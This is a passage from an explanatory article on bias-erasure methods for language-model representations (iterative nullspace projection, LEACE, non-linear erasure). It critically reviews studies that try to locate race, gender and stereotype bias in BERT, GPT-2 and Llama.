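| Repetition across layers | Layer 10 holds the applicant's race, and layer 11 copies it again from the name | An edit at layer 10 alone lasts for one layer |
| Non-linear encoding | Group A lies at 0, half of group B at 1 and the other half at −1 | The group averages already coincide, but distance from 0 still identifies the group |

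### Counting by repeated removal

The best-known way to count directions is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced as a debiasing method:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute.
2. Ablate the direction it uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and ablate its direction too.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats guessing the most common label.

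"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) reports an experiment on the embeddings of 7,500 words with a male association, 7,500 with a female one and 7,500 neutral words. Each of 35 rounds trained a linear classifier to predict gender and then removed the directions it used. Afterward, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. The paper concludes that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

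The number of rounds is a poor guide to the number of directions that carry the bias, because a classifier's direction isn't always the one along which the groups differ. In the earlier example with correlated noise, a new classifier still gets 68% right after we ablate the best classifier's direction. The method then needs another round, which deletes the rest of the two-dimensional activation. Ablating the difference of means instead reduces accuracy to 50% in one step and keeps the other axis.

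*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) gives a related explanation for support vector machines, the classifiers Ravfogel and colleagues used on word embeddings. When the groups are separable, such a classifier depends only on the points nearest the boundary. Most words lie further inside their group, so ablating the classifier's direction may leave the groups' averages far apart. This may also explain why, in an experiment on GPT-2, ablating an ordinary classifier's gender direction lowered a new classifier's accuracy only from 95% to 90% and hardly changed the model's output. Ablating a direction found by the erasure method RLACE lowered accuracy to about 50% and changed the output much more.

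Haghighatkhah and colleagues ablated the difference of means instead. For two classes, one projection reduced accuracy to 50.6%, while the iterative method needed 14 rounds to do the same. After 35 rounds of the iterative method, the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. But one mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave 0.478 on average, so most of the improvement came from deleting dimensions, whatever they contained.

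### Why two groups need only one direction

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier does no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation, which is why a single projection can be enough. "Better" here means a lower loss under any convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression.

A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activation. If both groups have the same average activation, they get the same average output, and under a convex loss, varying the output around that average cannot reduce the loss. If the average activations differ, a classifier can do better than a constant guess by letting its output vary slightly along the difference between them.

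The averages of two groups differ by a single vector, so removing one dimension is enough for a two-class label at a given layer. For k classes, k − 1 dimensions are enough. (Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so a threshold can still beat 50%. In the non-linear example in the table, the rule "above 0.5 means group B" is right 75% of the time if the groups are equally large.)

The LEACE method also makes the smallest average squared change that achieves this. With δ as the difference of means, C as the within-group covariance and μ as the overall average, its formula for two groups reduces to

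h − [w·(h − μ) / w·δ] δ, where w = C⁻¹δ

The method uses the classifier's vector w to compute how much to subtract from an activation, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means, δ. In the correlated-noise example with μ = 0, it turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₂, h₂), where 0.8h₂ is the best estimate of the noise in h₁ given h₂. The average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for ablating δ.

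The count therefore depends heavily on the method:

| Property | Iterative projection | Making the averages equal |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female, word embeddings | 14 rounds | 1 dimension |
| Male, female or neutral, word embeddings | 12 rounds | 2 dimensions |
| 18 parts of speech, BERT | 360 dimensions, with some information left | 17 dimensions |

The activation space of BERT, an early language model, has 768 dimensions, so iterative projection deleted almost half of them. The layer where part of speech seemed to matter most also depended on the removal method. Removing it harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with iterative projection and at layer 11 with LEACE.

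For the same reason, a large subspace is weak evidence. Nguyen and Tan, for example, chose the size of their 500-dimensional race subspace by searching over settings.

### One direction, but for which texts?

The theorem applies to the population used to compute the averages. In the free-text and list example, the overall difference is (1, 0) if both formats are equally common. Ablating that direction makes the overall averages equal, but the groups still differ by (0, 1) in free text and (0, −1) in lists. Removing race within each format therefore takes two dimensions, although one is enough for the combined data.

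Something similar probably happened when the LEACE researchers edited BERT's representations of biographies. Gender classifiers then did no better than chance, while the accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that classifiers may fail to detect gender across a whole dataset but still detect it within one profession, such as nursing, and in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on a single profession.

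Giving two groups the same average activation overall can be incompatible with giving them the same average within each category. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and the only information left in the activations is a 1 for qualified applicants and a 0 for the rest. The groups then have identical activations within each category, but their overall averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Closing that gap would require deleting the information about qualifications.

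He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict exists for any two-valued task and attribute that are correlated. They also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using one attribute as the task and trying to hide the other. In all four image models, the attribute they tried to hide was still detectable after LEACE among photographs with the same task label.

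Removing a single direction might equalize the average activations for Black and White applicants across all résumés, yet leave race readable from the activations for nursing applicants. Closing the gap within each job could require removing up to one direction per job. The encoding of race would then be distributed in a meaningful sense, because the difference between the groups would depend on the job.

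### What linear removal leaves

Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) examined the word embeddings from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. They took the 500 words with the strongest male association before the edit and the 500 with the strongest female association, and ran an algorithm that split them into two clusters without using the labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

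A linear classifier could have matched the clustering algorithm's 92.5%, because the algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two centres and so separates the clusters with a flat boundary. The result therefore doesn't show that the remaining information was non-linear. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a direction estimated from ten word pairs, which is not the difference of means for these thousand words, so the removal could have left linear information behind.

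When linear classifiers could no longer predict gender from the embeddings, a small neural network still could, with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds of iterative projection and 81.6% after a single mean projection. This suggests that non-linear information about gender remained, though some of it may be information about topics. The male-associated words in Gonen and Goldberg's lists include "teammates" and "training camp", and the female-associated ones include "sew" and "watercolors". A flexible classifier could recognise sport and crafts and infer gender from them, and preventing this would mean removing the information about those topics.

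In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) present a method for removing non-linear information about gender. They train one network to turn an activation into a code that is statistically independent of gender, and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the person's gender. When they applied the method to BERT's representations of biographies, classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, while profession accuracy stayed at about 74%. With the best earlier method, profession accuracy was about 61% at the same gender accuracy.

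Their guarantee assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text, which is false for biographies in which most nurses are women. They acknowledge that the assumption is idealised. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the general problem as largely open. *LEACE* conjectures that no general solution leaves the rest of the activation intact, because an activation could in principle hold information in encrypted form.

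A transformer's non-linear MLPs could use information that a linear edit leaves behind, but a classifier's success in recovering that information doesn't show that they do. A better test is to equalize the group averages within each job category and check whether the gap in hiring decisions remains.

### Signals that return in later layers

An edit can also fail because later layers compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one attention layer, another increased its effect on the output. This happened in Chinchilla 7B even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training and might teach it to compensate.

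A model can compensate for a removed component without storing a second copy of its information. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes MLP neurons that partly cancel what an earlier component wrote. Suppose an early component adds 10 to the score for "No" and a later one subtracts 7 in response, for a net effect of 3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. Someone who expected a drop of 10 might conclude that another component had stored the remaining 7.

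Editing every layer prevents later layers from restoring the signal, but an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so directions estimated from the unedited model may no longer fit. The LEACE paper therefore estimates the edit for one layer, applies it, runs the model to the next layer and estimates again. Removing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Predicting text depends on grammar throughout, though, so an effect is much easier to detect here than for race in hiring.

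### The 400-neuron study

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) found neurons that mattered greatly to a classifier but very little to the language model itself. D'Souza used pairs of sentences from StereoSet, such as "The Hispanic is usually dirty" and the same sentence with "clean" in place of "dirty". He recorded the outputs of all attention heads in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, then trained the classifier, a small neural network, to tell from these outputs which sentence in each pair was the stereotype. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama.

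He then estimated how much each attention head, and each neuron (here, a single number in a head's output) within the most important heads, contributed to the classifier. Removing about 5% of these neurons from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to 50%. But when he zeroed about 400 such neurons inside the model, the share of pairs in which the model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability fell only from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama. Since 50% would be neutral, the edit removed about 2% of the measured bias in GPT-2 and 7% in Llama.

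D'Souza's explanation is that many neurons support a single bias direction, so the remaining neurons still carry the signal. The example with 2,500 neurons shows that the arithmetic is plausible. Information in the word embeddings can also bypass the edited heads through the residual stream. However, the removed neurons were the ones with the most influence on the classifier. In his worked example, removing them halves the signal, a much larger effect than he found in the models.

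Alternatively, the classifier may have used information that hardly affects which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. A classifier trained only on GPT-2's word embeddings reached 73.4%, as good as the one trained on all its attention heads. It may have learned which words tend to appear in stereotyped sentences. For example, "dirty" is an unpleasant word whoever the sentence is about, but the StereoSet score depends on the probability the model assigns it after "The Hispanic is usually". This explanation fits the GPT-2 results better, though the comparison with word embeddings doesn't cover Llama.

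Two experiments could help separate the explanations. The first changes the group and keeps the trait, as in "The Norwegian is usually dirty". If the classifier still labels this as the stereotype, it is mostly responding to the trait word. The second ablates the whole difference of means between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences at every layer. If many neurons support one direction that the model uses, the StereoSet score should move much closer to 50%, while ablating random directions should have little effect.

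### "Us versus them" bias

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in the connections between components. They combined 165 identities with four templates to make 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and compared these with versions that used "they". They scored each prompt by the probability that the next word was a happy one minus the probability that it was an unhappy one. They then used gradients to estimate how much the score would change if the signal along each connection came from an altered prompt, such as one with "abc" in place of the identity.

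They call the bias localized because the connections with the highest estimates lie mainly in the middle and late layers, and removing the top 5% eliminated most of the total estimated effect. Direct tests support a weaker claim. When they kept only the top 30 connections, the resulting score differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Replacing the signals along the top 1% also changed the score much less than the estimates suggested:

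| Model | Bias reduction, top connections | Bias reduction, random connections | Fall in HellaSwag score, top connections | Fall in HellaSwag score, random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage. Disturbing random connections damaged this and other abilities about as much as disturbing the top connections did, so the result mostly shows that disturbing thousands of connections breaks a model. Prama and colleagues take the damage as evidence that the bias is entangled with general language processing, but entanglement specific to the bias would require that disturbing the top connections do clearly more damage than disturbing random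 ones.

The evidence for instability comes from comparing lists of the 300 highest-ranked connections. The lists for "we" and "they" prompts shared 76% of their connections in GPT-2 Small but only 33% in Llama-3. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its list for "we" prompts and Llama-2 kept 2%. But both Llama models have more than 540,000 connections. If many have similar estimates, a small change could alter which ones rank in the top 300 without changing what the model represents. Comparing the difference of means between "we" and "they" prompts before and after fine-tuning would test the representation more directly.

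It is also unclear whether these connections carry the bias. The method scored "we" and "they" prompts separately, with higher scores meaning more positive words. The published next-word scores are higher for "they" in all four models (0.246 against 0.175 in Llama-2, for example), which is the opposite of the bias under study unless the researchers reversed the sign for "they" prompts. In longer continuations, "we" prompts led to more positive text, as expected, by 0.06 to 0.11. The connections may therefore influence how positive the next word is, whichever group the prompt describes.

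### Why the count doesn't reveal the meaning

An encoding can represent a concept even when it is distributed across several dimensions and many neurons. Making the average activations of four racial groups equal can require removing three dimensions, because four points can differ in three independent ways. Each of those directions could be spread over thousands of neurons without being any less about race.

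Under the LEACE theorem, removing one dimension is enough to prevent linear classifiers from predicting any two-valued label, however arbitrary, such as whether a film review begins with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:", or whether a résumé has an odd number of words. So if removing one direction erases all linear information about whether an applicant is Black or White, that is no evidence that the direction represents race rather than a shortcut.
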